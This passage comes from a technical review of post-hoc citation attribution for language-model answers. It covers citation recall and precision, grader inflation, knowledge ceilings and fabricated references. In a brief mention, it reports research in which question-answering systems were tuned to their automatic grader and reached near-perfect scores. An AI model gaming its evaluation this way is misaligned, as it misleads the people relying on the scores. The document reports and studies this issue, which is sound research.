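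If the NLI model wrongly classified a passage giving a magnitude of 7.8 as entailing claim 3, the system would cite that passage and the evaluator would count the citation as correct. The Lituya Bay answer would score 3/4 for recall and 3/3 for precision, when the correct figures are 2/4 and 2/3. Only a check by people or a different model could reveal the error.

Ye and colleagues use TRUE both to choose POSTATTR's citations and to score them. For each claim, their version cites the passage that TRUE scores highest, so no other choice of one passage per claim from the same candidates could score higher. Its precision is not automatically 100%, because it appears to have no threshold. Their own system, AGREE, also benefits, because it was trained to cite on examples selected by TRUE.

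The table above gives an idea of how large such an effect can be. For the "best of four" row, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the system kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On ASQA, this raised recall from 75.3 to 83.9 as measured by TRUE, but only from 74.7 to 79.3 as rated by people, a gain about half as large. On ELI5, the gain was 10.2 points in the automatic scores and 8.9 in the human ratings.

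Some inflation is likely whenever a system selects by an imperfect score, because the highest-scoring candidate is often one the grader overrated. POSTATTR selects this way for every claim, but it chooses among passages rather than whole answers.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) reports the same pattern in document search. The researchers used UMBRELA, an automatic relevance grader, both to reorder the search results of TREC 2024 systems and to score the new order. The reordering improved the results, but by less than the scores indicated, and the scores' ranking of the top systems no longer matched that of human judges. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately tuned a question-answering system to its grader. The system achieved near-perfect scores when it had access to, or could predict, parts of the evaluation such as the grader's prompt.

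Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. When Thakur and colleagues gave their disputed pairs to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, it agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the original human judges. Two language models may therefore share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

There is less evidence that a model favours answers from its own family. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) hid contradictions in the sources that models answered from, then had several models judge the same answers against the original sources. It found no clear sign that the judges were lenient towards their own model's answers. For post-hoc attribution, which model chose the citations matters more than which model wrote the answer.

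### Other measures with similar names

Scores from different papers are not always comparable, even when the papers use the same words. Gao, Dai and colleagues, for example, measure attribution in RARR by taking each sentence's highest NLI score against any snippet in a shared list of evidence, then averaging these scores:

attribution = average over sentences *s* of the maximum over snippets *e* of NLI(*e*, *s*)

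If the four Lituya Bay claims are treated as sentences, their highest scores are 0.94, 0.91, 0.04 and 0.31, which average 0.55. A claim can get part of a point without being entailed, so this does not mean that 55% of the claims have support. The measure scores each snippet separately, so claim 4 gets only 0.31. The human version lets annotators use the whole list of snippets, so they could give claim 4 full credit. Neither version penalises irrelevant snippets.

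The scores also depend on how an evaluator divides the answer. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes a method called ALiiCE that splits sentences into smaller claims before calculating recall and precision. If claim 4 were split into one claim about the height and another about the data, a single passage could support each. Recall for the full rule would rise from 2/4 to 4/5 with no change to the answer or the corpus.

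Other researchers compare citations with a fixed list of correct ones. Recall is then the share of the list that the system cites, and precision is the share of its citations that are on the list. Citing a valid source that is missing from the list counts as an error.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (*One Fact, Many Places*, 2026) measured the effect on MMDocRAG, a benchmark of questions about long documents. For 28% of the questions they examined, a passage or image outside the benchmark's list was enough to establish a required fact. When they gave credit for such sources, 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 competitive systems reversed, and one system rose from 20th to 4th. A language model made most of the annotations, but two human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed 13 of the 15 cases it had identified in this benchmark. They judged the other two to be looser matches.

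Fixed lists are a particular problem for post-hoc attribution because the system searches for sources to support wording that the list's compilers never saw. Lists drawn from human writing may also include references that are not very relevant. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) used a language model to rate how relevant academic papers' references were to the papers' topics. Only 51% of the human-chosen references scored at least 60 out of 100, compared with 86% of those chosen by a search model. Topical relevance is only one reason to cite a paper, but the result suggests that a low score against such a list does not necessarily mean the citations are poor.

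Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, nearly reverse the two terms. They remove the citations to a passage from a model's text and ask people which sentences should cite it. Their recall is the share of the model's original citing sentences that people select, which is closer to ALCE's precision. Their precision is the share of the sentences people select that originally cited the passage, so it falls when the model leaves out citations that people think it needs.

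## How well do the attached sources support closed-book answers?

In most published comparisons, the attached sources support closed-book answers poorly. When language models wrote sentences or lists from memory and software then attached a source to each claim, automatic grading found that the sources fully supported 9% to 38% of the claims. The same models usually scored higher when they wrote from retrieved passages. Post-hoc attribution worked better for short factual answers, and human raters found that the attached passage supported roughly half of them.

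These experiments date from 2022 and 2023. They used ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM, Llama 2 and text-bison (a Google model), all of which newer models have replaced. The figures may not hold for current models.

### ChatGPT with and without passages

In the simplest comparison, Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 1,000 questions from each of three datasets in two ways. In the closed-book version, ChatGPT saw only the instructions and the question, and POSTCITE then added a source to each claim. In the other version, the prompt also contained the five top-ranked passages, and ChatGPT cited them as it wrote. The datasets were ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, which asks for lists, such as the films in which the actress Gong Li appeared.

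| Dataset | Citation recall, closed-book with POSTCITE | Citation recall, five passages | Correctness, closed-book | Correctness, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 26.7 | 73.6 | 38.3 | 40.4 |
| QAMPARI | 10.0 | 20.5 | 32.9 | 20.8 |
| ELI5 | 15.5 | 51.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 |

The table leaves out citation precision, which equals recall for the closed-book answers because each claim has exactly one citation. Correctness means something different in each dataset. For ASQA, it is the share of the expected short answers that appear word for word in the model's answer. For QAMPARI, it is the share of the correct items that the model lists, and listing any five earns full marks. For ELI5, a language model wrote three key claims for each question, and correctness is the share of those claims that the answer entails, according to TRUE.

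Citation recall was higher with passages in the prompt than with closed-book answers: 47 points higher on ASQA, twice as high on QAMPARI and more than three times as high on ELI5. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the team repeated both set-ups with three random seeds and the standard deviation of recall on ASQA was about one point.

The closed-book answers compared better on correctness, where they were only about two points behind on ASQA and ahead on the other two datasets. Low citation recall therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT knew little about the questions. But the unsupported claims may still be false, because the correctness measures check whether an answer contains the expected facts and ignore most of what else it says.

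Some of the closed-book advantage in correctness comes from longer answers. On QAMPARI, ChatGPT listed an average of 17 items from memory but five when it had passages. The items were about equally accurate, at 19.8% and 20.8%, so the longer lists had more chances to include correct ones.

Because the closed-book lists were longer, they appear to have given readers slightly more properly sourced items despite their lower recall. Ten per cent of their 17 items is about 1.7 supported items per question, while 20.5% of the five items in the lists written from passages is about 1.0. These are rough estimates because the published percentages are averages over questions. By the same estimates, the closed-book lists also had about 15 items whose citations failed, compared with about four in the lists written from passages.

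Having passages in the prompt did not guarantee good citations. With three passages in its prompt, LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model without instruction training, scored 10.6 for citation recall on ASQA and 3.1 on ELI5. Closed-book ChatGPT with POSTCITE did better on both. Gao, Yen and colleagues observed that the original LLaMA models could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong one or none at all. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, scored 15.6 on ELI5, almost the same as closed-book ChatGPT. A fair comparison of supplying sources before and after the answer is written therefore has to use the same model for both. The team did not run GPT-4 closed-book, so their results can't show whether a more knowledgeable model would have narrowed the gap.

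### Adding an NLI model

POSTCITE chooses passages by similarity alone, so its low scores might come from crude linking. Ye and colleagues tested this by comparing it, under the name POSTSEARCH, with POSTATTR, which adds an NLI model. They also tested two systems that answer from passages: a model prompted with passages and a few worked examples, and their own tuned system, AGREE.

Three of their five datasets were new to this comparison. Natural Questions contains real Google searches. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, such as whether Robert Wadlow, who was 8 feet 11 inches tall, could have seen the bald spot on Frankenstein's monster from above. The third is a private set of 580 customer-support questions, with a company's own documents as the corpus. The table gives citation recall.

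| Model and dataset | POSTSEARCH | POSTATTR | Prompting with passages | AGREE, with repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-bison, Natural Questions | 29.7 | 31.5 | 52.1 | 70.1 |
| text-bison, StrategyQA | 20.1 | 18.4 | 13.6 | 39.2 |
| text-bison, ASQA | 19.2 | 38.0 | 47.3 | 73.2 |
| text-bison, QAMPARI | 16.2 | 18.5 | 22.7 | 62.9 |
| text-bison, customer support | 15.9 | 20.1 | 30.2 | 57.2 |
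| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 17.5 | 26.0 | 42.8 | 62.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, StrategyQA | 8.7 | 12.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, ASQA | 23.6 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 64.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, QAMPARI | 27.5 | 28.9 | 10.2 | 51.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, customer support | 13.4 | 18.7 | 30.6 | 50.4 |

Prompting with passages beat both post-hoc methods in eight of the ten rows, and AGREE came first in all ten. Most of AGREE's lead came from tuning. On ASQA with text-bison, AGREE had already reached 65.9 before any repeated searches.

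The post-hoc methods beat prompting for text-bison on StrategyQA and for Llama-2-13B on QAMPARI. On StrategyQA, the prompted text-bison seems to have left many sentences without a citation. Its precision was 27.8 and its recall was 13.6, so if each sentence had at most one citation, it cited a source for only about half of them. The citations it did give were more reliable than those of the post-hoc methods, which had precisions of 20.1 and 18.4.

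On QAMPARI, the prompted Llama-2-13B's citations were poor, with a precision of 10.4 and a recall of 10.2. Because these scores are almost equal, missing citations can't explain the result. The closed-book lists had more of their items supported, but they were less useful because they contained fewer of the answers a reader wanted, with a correctness of 12.0 against 21.0 for the prompted model.

Text-bison was about as correct closed-book as when it was prompted with passages. On Natural Questions, for example, its answers contained 45.1% of the expected short answers without passages and 47.6% with them. Llama-2-13B fell further without passages, from 45.8% to 35.9%. But removing the passages lowered citation recall on these questions by more than 20 points, even for text-bison.

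### What the gap between the two methods shows

If both post-hoc methods start from the same answers, any difference in their scores must come from how they find and choose passages. POSTATTR scored higher in nine of the ten rows. The median difference was four points, which is small compared with the gap to AGREE.

The largest gain in recall, from 19.2 to 38.0 for text-bison on ASQA, is the hardest to interpret. The two methods' correctness scores were 38.4 and 35.1, so they probably did not start from the same answers. For Llama-2-13B on the same dataset, both methods scored 25.0 on correctness, and recall rose from 23.6 to 33.6. Ten points is therefore a better estimate of how much improved linking can raise recall on ASQA.

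The gap doesn't measure the effect of the NLI model alone, because POSTATTR also searches by claim instead of by question. This difference in search probably explains why POSTATTR scored lower than POSTSEARCH on StrategyQA (18.4 against 20.1). TRUE both chose and graded POSTATTR's citations, so POSTATTR could not have scored lower if the two had the same answers and candidate passages. Its search most likely missed some useful passages.

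Using TRUE both to choose passages and to score them favours POSTATTR, which makes its low scores more informative. A recall of 31.5 on Natural Questions means that, for 68.5% of text-bison's claims, TRUE classified none of the available passages as supporting the claim. On the customer-support questions, the figure was about 80%. Choosing differently among the same passages could not have raised these scores. Much of the loss must have happened earlier, because either the search missed a supporting passage or the model wrote something that no passage in the corpus supports.

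A smaller experiment by Gao, Yen and colleagues points the same way. They trained Fusion-in-Decoder, a small question-answering model, on more than 4,000 ASQA examples. It wrote its answers from five passages but did not cite them, and POSTCITE added the citations afterwards:

| Answers that POSTCITE linked | Recall, ASQA | Recall, ELI5 | Correctness, ASQA | Correctness, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
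| ChatGPT, closed-book | 26.7 | 15.5 | 38.3 | 18.6 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, five passages | 58.1 | 39.3 | 28.4 | 4.4 |

The same linking method more than doubled its recall when the answers came from passages, even though those answers were less correct. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ as well as the order of the steps, and a small model may stay closer to the wording of its passages than ChatGPT would. Still, POSTCITE's reliance on similarity can't be the main reason for its low scores on closed-book answers, since the method did much better on answers that came from passages.

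### Short answers judged by people

The gap was smaller in the short-answer experiments of Bohnet and colleagues, where human raters judged answers to 1,000 questions drawn at random from Natural Questions. The best version of their post-hoc system showed PaLM 64 example questions similar to the new one. The raters found that the cited passage supported 55.6% of this system's answers, compared with 65.5% for the best retrieve-then-read system. Each figure has a standard error of 1.5 points.

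As with ChatGPT, the closed-book answers did well on correctness, matching the dataset's reference answers 49.5% of the time, against 41.1% for the retrieve-then-read system. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order of the steps, because the models also differed in size and training. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and no task-specific training, while the retrieve-then-read system used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the full Natural Questions training set.

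The retrieve-then-read advantage also depended on the retriever. With BM25, raters found support for 48.5% of the best retrieve-then-read answers and 49.1% of the best post-hoc ones, a difference well within the margin of error. With a version of GTR that the researchers had tuned on Natural Questions, the figures rose to 65.5% and 55.6%. The retrieve-then-read system gained more, probably because only it can write its answer to fit a good passage.

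Bohnet and colleagues also tried improving the two halves of the post-hoc system separately. Choosing sample questions similar to the new question, rather than at random, raised the match with reference answers from 39.5% to 49.5%, but raised the share of supported answers by at most 3.7 points in any version of the system. Part of the ten-point gain may have come from PaLM learning the expected format, which would make more answers match without making them truer.

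In another version, an NLI model chose among the 50 retrieved passages, much as in POSTATTR. Support for the post-hoc answers rose from 55.6% to 59.0%, a 3.4-point gain that is close to the median in Ye and colleagues' experiments. People did the grading here, so the NLI model could not inflate the result. The same change raised the retrieve-then-read system to 71.4%. Choosing passages by entailment seems to help a little, but it did not close the gap between post-hoc attribution and retrieve-then-read.

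These percentages are not directly comparable with citation recall for long answers, because a short answer such as a name or date makes only one claim, while a paragraph may make several that are harder to source.

### Expert judgements of GPT-4's answers

Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *EXPERTQA*, tested post-hoc attribution on GPT-4 with questions written by experts in 32 fields. Each expert had formal education and at least three years' work experience in their field. They wrote 2,177 questions, including one about how licensing a small modular nuclear reactor would differ from licensing a large plant. Most of the experts then judged answers to their own questions claim by claim.

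In two of the six systems, which were post-hoc, GPT-4 answered from memory and software then found evidence for each claim, either through Google or in Sphere, the web collection that ALCE uses for ELI5. In two others, which were retrieve-then-read, GPT-4 answered from evidence retrieved from the same places. The post-hoc systems attached a source to every claim, while the retrieve-then-read systems left 18% of the claims that needed a citation without one. When the retrieve-then-read systems did cite a source, the experts more often found that it fully supported the claim.

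Refusals complicate this comparison. GPT-4 declined to answer 23% of the questions when it had evidence from Google and 38% when it had evidence from Sphere, but none when answering from memory. Malaviya and colleagues left the refusals out of the evaluation, so the retrieve-then-read systems avoided many questions with poor evidence, while the post-hoc systems had to find sources for every answer.

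The experts' judgements also show that the share of supported claims can give an incomplete picture. In the 399 post-hoc answers with Google evidence, they found 1,500 claims that needed a citation and had complete support, or about 3.8 per answer. In the 452 retrieve-then-read answers, they found 1,415, or about 3.1 per answer. With Sphere, the averages were 2.9 and 2.6 respectively. Like ChatGPT's long lists on QAMPARI, the closed-book answers seem to have contained more supported claims and more unsupported ones. The experts also rated 87–89% of the answers GPT-4 wrote from memory as useful, compared with 73–80% of those from systems that used retrieved evidence.

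A source could fully support an answer and still be a poor one. For a question about breast cancer, the search in Sphere returned a blog comment, which the expert judged unreliable. Google results did considerably better on reliability, whether the search came before or after the answer was written.

### Do the automatic grades underrate post-hoc citations?

Malaviya and colleagues also ran TRUE on the claims that the experts had judged to need a citation and to have complete support. If TRUE's judgments always matched the experts', it would accept all of these claims.

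| Source of evidence | Accepted by TRUE, post-hoc | Accepted by TRUE, retrieve-then-read |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 28% | 69% |
| Google | 24% | 78% |

TRUE thus rejected most of the good citations in the post-hoc answers but accepted most of those in the retrieve-then-read answers. A likely reason is that a model writing from a passage tends to reuse the passage's wording, which makes the support easier for TRUE to detect. But when TRUE did accept a post-hoc citation, the experts agreed about nine times out of ten.

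Some of these disagreements depend on how strict the standard is. One post-hoc claim was that baking soda or calcium carbonate can raise the pH of acidic water. The attached passage described adding alkalis to a swimming pool and named baking soda, but did not mention calcium carbonate. The expert, who presumably knew that calcium carbonate is alkaline, judged the support complete, while TRUE rejected it. A stricter human judge might also have rejected it. After further training on some of the experts' judgements, TRUE accepted at least 95% of the citations the experts had accepted in post-hoc answers, but it also accepted more that they had not.

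If TRUE made similar errors in the ALCE and AGREE experiments, the post-hoc scores there are too low, and so is the estimate of how many claims had no supporting passage. The size of the error is uncertain. When evidence in *EXPERTQA* was too long for TRUE, the model was given only the two most promising sentences, whereas ALCE's passages have just 100 words. In Bohnet and colleagues' short-answer experiments, human raters accepted more post-hoc citations than the NLI model did for all eight versions of the system, but never by more than seven points. An error of that size would explain only a small part of the 47-point gap on ASQA.

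## Why does the result depend on what the model already knows?

A post-hoc search can find a source for a claim, but it can't supply a fact the model didn't know. In the Lituya Bay example, the search found the earthquake's correct magnitude, but the answer still gave the wrong one. A model that had read the passage first could have copied the correct figure.

### The ceiling on citation recall

Suppose an answer has *n* claims, the corpus supports *s* of them, and the system finds and cites an adequate source for *f* of those. Then:

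recall = *f* / *n* = (*s* / *n*) × (*f* / *s*)

Post-hoc attribution can find supporting sources only for claims that the corpus supports, so its recall can't exceed the share of the answer's claims that the corpus supports. A better retriever or NLI model can find sources for more of the supported claims, but it can't change that share. In retrieve-then-read, the model can raise the share by writing claims that fit the retrieved passages, even if it knew nothing about the subject beforehand.

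The model's knowledge matters because an accurate corpus supports few false claims. For short factual questions, this gives a simple estimate of the ceiling. Let *c* be the share of questions the model answers correctly and *w* the share it answers wrongly, with the model declining the rest. If the corpus supports every correct answer and no wrong one:

highest possible recall = *c* / (*c* + *w*)

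Declining to answer some questions can raise the maximum share of a model's answers that can be sourced, but the share of all questions that end up with a sourced answer still can't exceed *c*, the share the model answers correctly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models without search tools on 1,000 obscure factual questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% correctly and declined 1.1%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% correctly and declined 64.5%. The maximum share of answers that can be sourced is almost the same for both, at 56% for Gemini and 54% for Claude. But out of every 100 questions asked, a perfect linking system could source about 55 answers for Gemini and 19 for Claude.

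### Rare, recent and private facts

Ye and colleagues argue that post-hoc citing may not extend well to less-known facts. They cite *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which tested 16 models on about 18,000 questions about films, books, academic research and general subjects. Sun and colleagues ranked the people and things in their questions by popularity, using measures such as the number of votes a film had received, and split them into three groups that each hold a third of the total popularity. The "head" is the small group of most popular entries, the "torso" is the next group, and the "tail" is everything else. For film titles, the head has 767 entries and the tail has more than 7.5 million.

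The models were prompted to answer "unsure" when they weren't confident. The table gives percentages of questions, with ceilings calculated from the formula above.

| Popularity | GPT-4, right | GPT-4, wrong | GPT-4, ceiling | Llama 2 70B, right | Llama 2 70B, wrong | Llama 2 70B, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 63 | 16.2 | 30.3 | 35 |
| Torso | 33.4 | 19.7 | 63 | 13.2 | 33.0 | 29 |
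| Tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 54 | 6.1 | 38.6 | 14 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by more than half between the head and the tail, but its ceiling fell by only nine points because it answered "unsure" more often. Llama 2 gave more wrong answers about obscure subjects, so its ceiling fell much further. A post-hoc system therefore benefits from a model that answers "unsure" instead of giving a wrong answer, as well as from one that answers more questions correctly.

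Accuracy also depended on the subject. GPT-4's accuracy on films fell from 59.3% for the head to 10.9% for the tail, while on academic research it was 15.8% even for the head. Some errors look like confusion with something more famous. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods.

Events after a model's training cutoff are a more extreme case, because the model can only guess or decline. Adding new documents to the corpus doesn't help if the model never makes the claims they support. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) provides indirect evidence about the effect of recency from an audit of academic references that ten models produced from memory. Every model fabricated a larger share of its references when asked for recent work than when asked for foundational work. Naser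 suggests that recent publications may postdate the training data or appear in too few documents for a model to learn them reliably.

Private documents pose the same problem because a model normally can't learn their contents. This may help explain why POSTATTR had low citation recall on Ye and colleagues' private customer-support questions.

Training a model on the documents may not solve this. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on questions about fictional documents written after its training cutoff. Without training on the documents, it answered 24.2% correctly, presumably by guessing from the questions. Training on the documents with their titles attached raised this to 24.8%, and a much more intensive method raised it to 31.9%. A larger model might learn more, but a model that could read the relevant document would not need to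 memorise it.

### How much do newer models know?

Models now know far more than those in the early post-hoc experiments. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, had 15 models answer 2,104 questions from memory. The questions reflect what many users want to know. The researchers chose less common topics and kept only questions that none of five open models had answered correctly. Human annotators confirmed that Wikipedia contained every answer, so any failure came from the model and not from a gap in the corpus.

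Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly and declined 1.4%. GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered 16.0% correctly and declined 67.6%. With Wikipedia as the corpus, the ceiling would be about 78% for Gemini 3 Pro and 50% for GPT-5 mini.

The models' accuracy differed much less when they could search. In another part of the same benchmark, they used a search engine to answer a different set of difficult questions. Their accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 83.8%, with GPT-5 mini at 67.9%, compared with a range of 15.7% to 76.4% from memory. The two sets of questions aren't equally hard, so the scores don't show exactly how much searching helped. But they suggest that a model's own knowledge matters less when it can search before answering.

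Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software for *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, and told models to answer only if they were confident. In November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* website later gave a best score of 57%, for GPT-5.5, and the company then reported 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026, it replaced the question set with a harder one, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

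The following percentages come from the published scores. Some of the figures for right and wrong answers are calculated from other measures, and the ceilings do not account for partly correct answers.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 44 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68 | 22 | 76 |
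| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59 | 5 | 93 |

Gemini 4 Carbon knew less than Claude Fable 5.1 but gave far fewer wrong answers. If the corpus contained all the facts, a post-hoc system could in principle find sources for almost everything Gemini 4 Carbon wrote, but more questions would go without a full answer.

Designers can influence this trade-off through the prompt. In *SimpleQA Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI reran the benchmark. When given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. When Epoch AI added an instruction to give a best guess, with no penalty for being wrong, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. For post-hoc attribution, telling the model to decline rather than guess makes more sense, because a wrong guess adds a claim that the corpus is unlikely to support.

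These ceilings don't predict citation recall for ordinary questions, because the benchmarks use deliberately hard questions and a model writing a paragraph can choose which details to include. The benchmarks also mostly avoid the newest facts. Cheng and colleagues use only facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date, and fewer than 2% of Jackson and colleagues' original questions depend on information that first became public in 2025. Dependence on parametric knowledge has therefore eased considerably for established public facts, but these results give little reason to think it has eased for recent events or private documents.

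### Can reading passages make an answer worse?

Passages retrieved before a model answers can mislead it. Gao, Yen and colleagues found that closed-book ChatGPT, which answers without retrieved passages, was more often correct on some of their datasets, and they attribute this to irrelevant passages distracting the models that use retrieval. If retrieval returns five passages about the wrong subject, a model that could have answered correctly from memory may rely on them instead.

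Ye and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. Text-bison answered 75.5% of StrategyQA questions correctly from memory and 74.5% when prompted with passages. That difference is about five of the 460 questions, so it could easily be chance. On QAMPARI, it scored 22.5 for correctness from memory and 20.3 with passages. Llama-2-13B did better with passages on both datasets, perhaps because it had less knowledge to begin with, so the passages could add more.

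More recent results suggest that strong models can handle irrelevant text, at least on simple questions. Haas and colleagues report that models score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when they can use tools, compared with a best score of 55.3% without them. Search results usually include some irrelevant text, so it can't be a serious obstacle on these questions. But a model with a search tool can try another query, which isn't possible in a basic retrieve-then-read system, where the model has to use whatever the retriever supplies.

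Poor retrieval still causes problems for smaller models. Huang and colleagues compared a model they trained to answer and cite from memory with a system that answered from five retrieved documents. They varied retrieval quality by mixing results from BM25, the weaker retriever in this test, with results from a stronger one. The model working from memory did better than the other system when retrieval was poor but worse when it was good. A combination of the two generally did best.

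Poor retrieval also leaves out useful evidence, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distraction. A more direct test would be to take questions that a current model answers correctly from memory, add irrelevant passages to the prompt, and count how many answers become wrong. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the closed-book advantage in the 2023 experiments remains in current models.

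### Why not ask the model for its sources?

The main problem with asking a model for the source of a fact it knows, instead of searching for one afterwards, is that models invent references. Naser collected 69,557 academic references from ten models and looked for each one in three scholarly databases. Naser classified 45.3% of GPT-4o-mini's references as fabricated, compared with 11.4% for the newer GPT-5-mini. But the rate rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for the newer Claude Haiku 4.5.

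These rates depend heavily on the definition of a match. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how closely its title, authors and year matched a database entry, and counted anything below 80 as fabricated. With a cut-off of 65, the rate was 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.3% for GPT-5-mini, a much smaller improvement than with the cut-off of 80. The lower cut-off probably gives a better estimate of how many references don't exist at all, because a model with web search checked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 to be genuine. GPT-4o-mini often seems to have recalled a real paper but got some of the details wrong.

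Greater caution may explain part of the improvement. GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini in response to the same prompts.

As with facts, the models did better on subjects that are probably common in their training data. They fabricated 26.6% of references in language processing and AI and 50.1% in structural engineering. References that a model repeated were also more likely to be real. Those it gave in at least two of three attempts matched a database entry 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave only once.

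Even a real reference may not support the claim. Naser's audit checked only whether the papers existed. Post-hoc attribution avoids fabricated references because it cites only sources from the corpus. It can also check the source's text against the claim.

Huang and colleagues tried to train models to cite from memory more reliably. Their simplest method attached a title to each document during training. Their main method, Active Indexing, added two kinds of artificial questions and answers. Some were about the contents of a named document, and others gave facts from several documents with the right titles attached. The software also restricted citations to titles in the corpus, so the model couldn't invent one.

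| Citation precision (%) | ASQA | ELI5 | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, titles attached | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Active Indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not tested |

Active Indexing helped a lot, but at least two-thirds of the citations still failed. On the questions about scientific papers, GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy and zero for citation precision, so knowing a fact is evidently different from knowing which document contains it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, since the software didn't restrict it to real titles and the researchers used a language model to write some of the ELI5 titles. GPT-4.1's score on ASQA may also overstate its memory for sources, because a Wikipedia article's title is often the name of its subject.

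Repeating the documents more often in training didn't solve the problem. In a separate test on the fictional documents, repetition raised the model's accuracy at naming a document from its full text from 27.0% to 74.6%. But its accuracy at naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%, compared with 54.2% under Active Indexing. However, Active Indexing requires much more training, because it added about seven times as much text as the original documents contained.

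A different approach is to have the model write out what it remembers and label it as memory. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, train models to cite retrieved documents where possible and their own recollections elsewhere. One of their examples asks for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A retrieved document supports the claim that the treaty was signed in the Netherlands. For the capital, the model cites its own statement that it is Amsterdam, with a confidence score of 0.8. The score indicates how sure the model is, but the statement isn't independent evidence, because if the model had misremembered the capital, its reference would contain the same mistake.

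## Why do true claims end up without a source?

False claims should usually go unsourced, but true claims can too if the corpus has no passage that supports them, the retriever misses the passage, or the NLI model rejects it.

### Where the losses occur

Let *a* be the share of true claims that the corpus supports. Let *b* be the share of those claims for which the retriever finds a supporting passage, and *c* the share of those for which the NLI model accepts it. Then:

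share of true claims that get a good source = *a* × *b* × *c*

Suppose the three rates are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.85 (invented figures). Out of 100 true claims, 10 have no support in the corpus, the retriever misses the support for 27, and the NLI model rejects it for about 9. These moderate losses leave only about 54 claims with a source (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.54). The table shows what would happen if one stage became perfect and the others stayed the same.

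| Change | True claims with a good source |
|---|---|
| None | 53.6% |
| The corpus supports every true claim | 59.5% |
| The NLI model accepts every supporting passage | 63.0% |
| The retriever finds every supporting passage | 76.5% |

The retriever is the best stage to improve because it has the lowest success rate. The actual gain would probably be smaller than the rates imply, because the passages a retriever misses are often worded differently from the claim, and an NLI model is also more likely to reject such passages.

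Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, measured two similar rates on a related task. They removed the citation from 299 passages in scientific papers and had models search for the paper that the author had cited. Searches by GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, returned the right paper for 70.9% of the passages. When the right paper was returned, the model chose it 89.8% of the time, for an overall success rate of 63.7%. In every 100 passages, the search missed the right paper for about 29, and the model found it but did not choose it for about seven.

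Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose cited paper could be found with a simple query, so searches on unfiltered passages may miss more sources. However, they also counted every other paper as wrong, even if it supported the passage equally well. Saxena and colleagues also identify retrieval as the main factor in citation accuracy.

### Claims that nobody writes down

Some true claims, such as Gao, Dai and colleagues' example "Video games require electricity", are so obvious that people rarely state them. Their web searches for support for such claims tended to return articles about related but different topics. The searches worked best for claims about a particular film, person or major event, and less well for claims about generic objects or abstract ideas.

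In these cases, it is hard to tell whether the corpus lacks a supporting page or the retriever missed it, because nobody can check the whole web. The missing source matters little to readers, since few people need one for the fact that video games require electricity, but it still lowers citation recall.

A model's own conclusions can also lack a source. One of PaLM's answers in Gao, Dai and colleagues' paper includes the facts that Mount Wycheproof is 70 metres high and that Edmund Hillary climbed Everest, then the conclusion that Hillary would find Mount Wycheproof easy. A corpus could easily support both facts, but it probably has no page that draws the conclusion.

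Human raters judged that the evidence fully supported 24.5% of the sentences in PaLM's unedited answers to reasoning questions, compared with 35.4% in its unedited answers to Natural Questions. The answers include false claims, so a lack of sources for true conclusions can explain only part of the difference.

### Claims worded unlike their source

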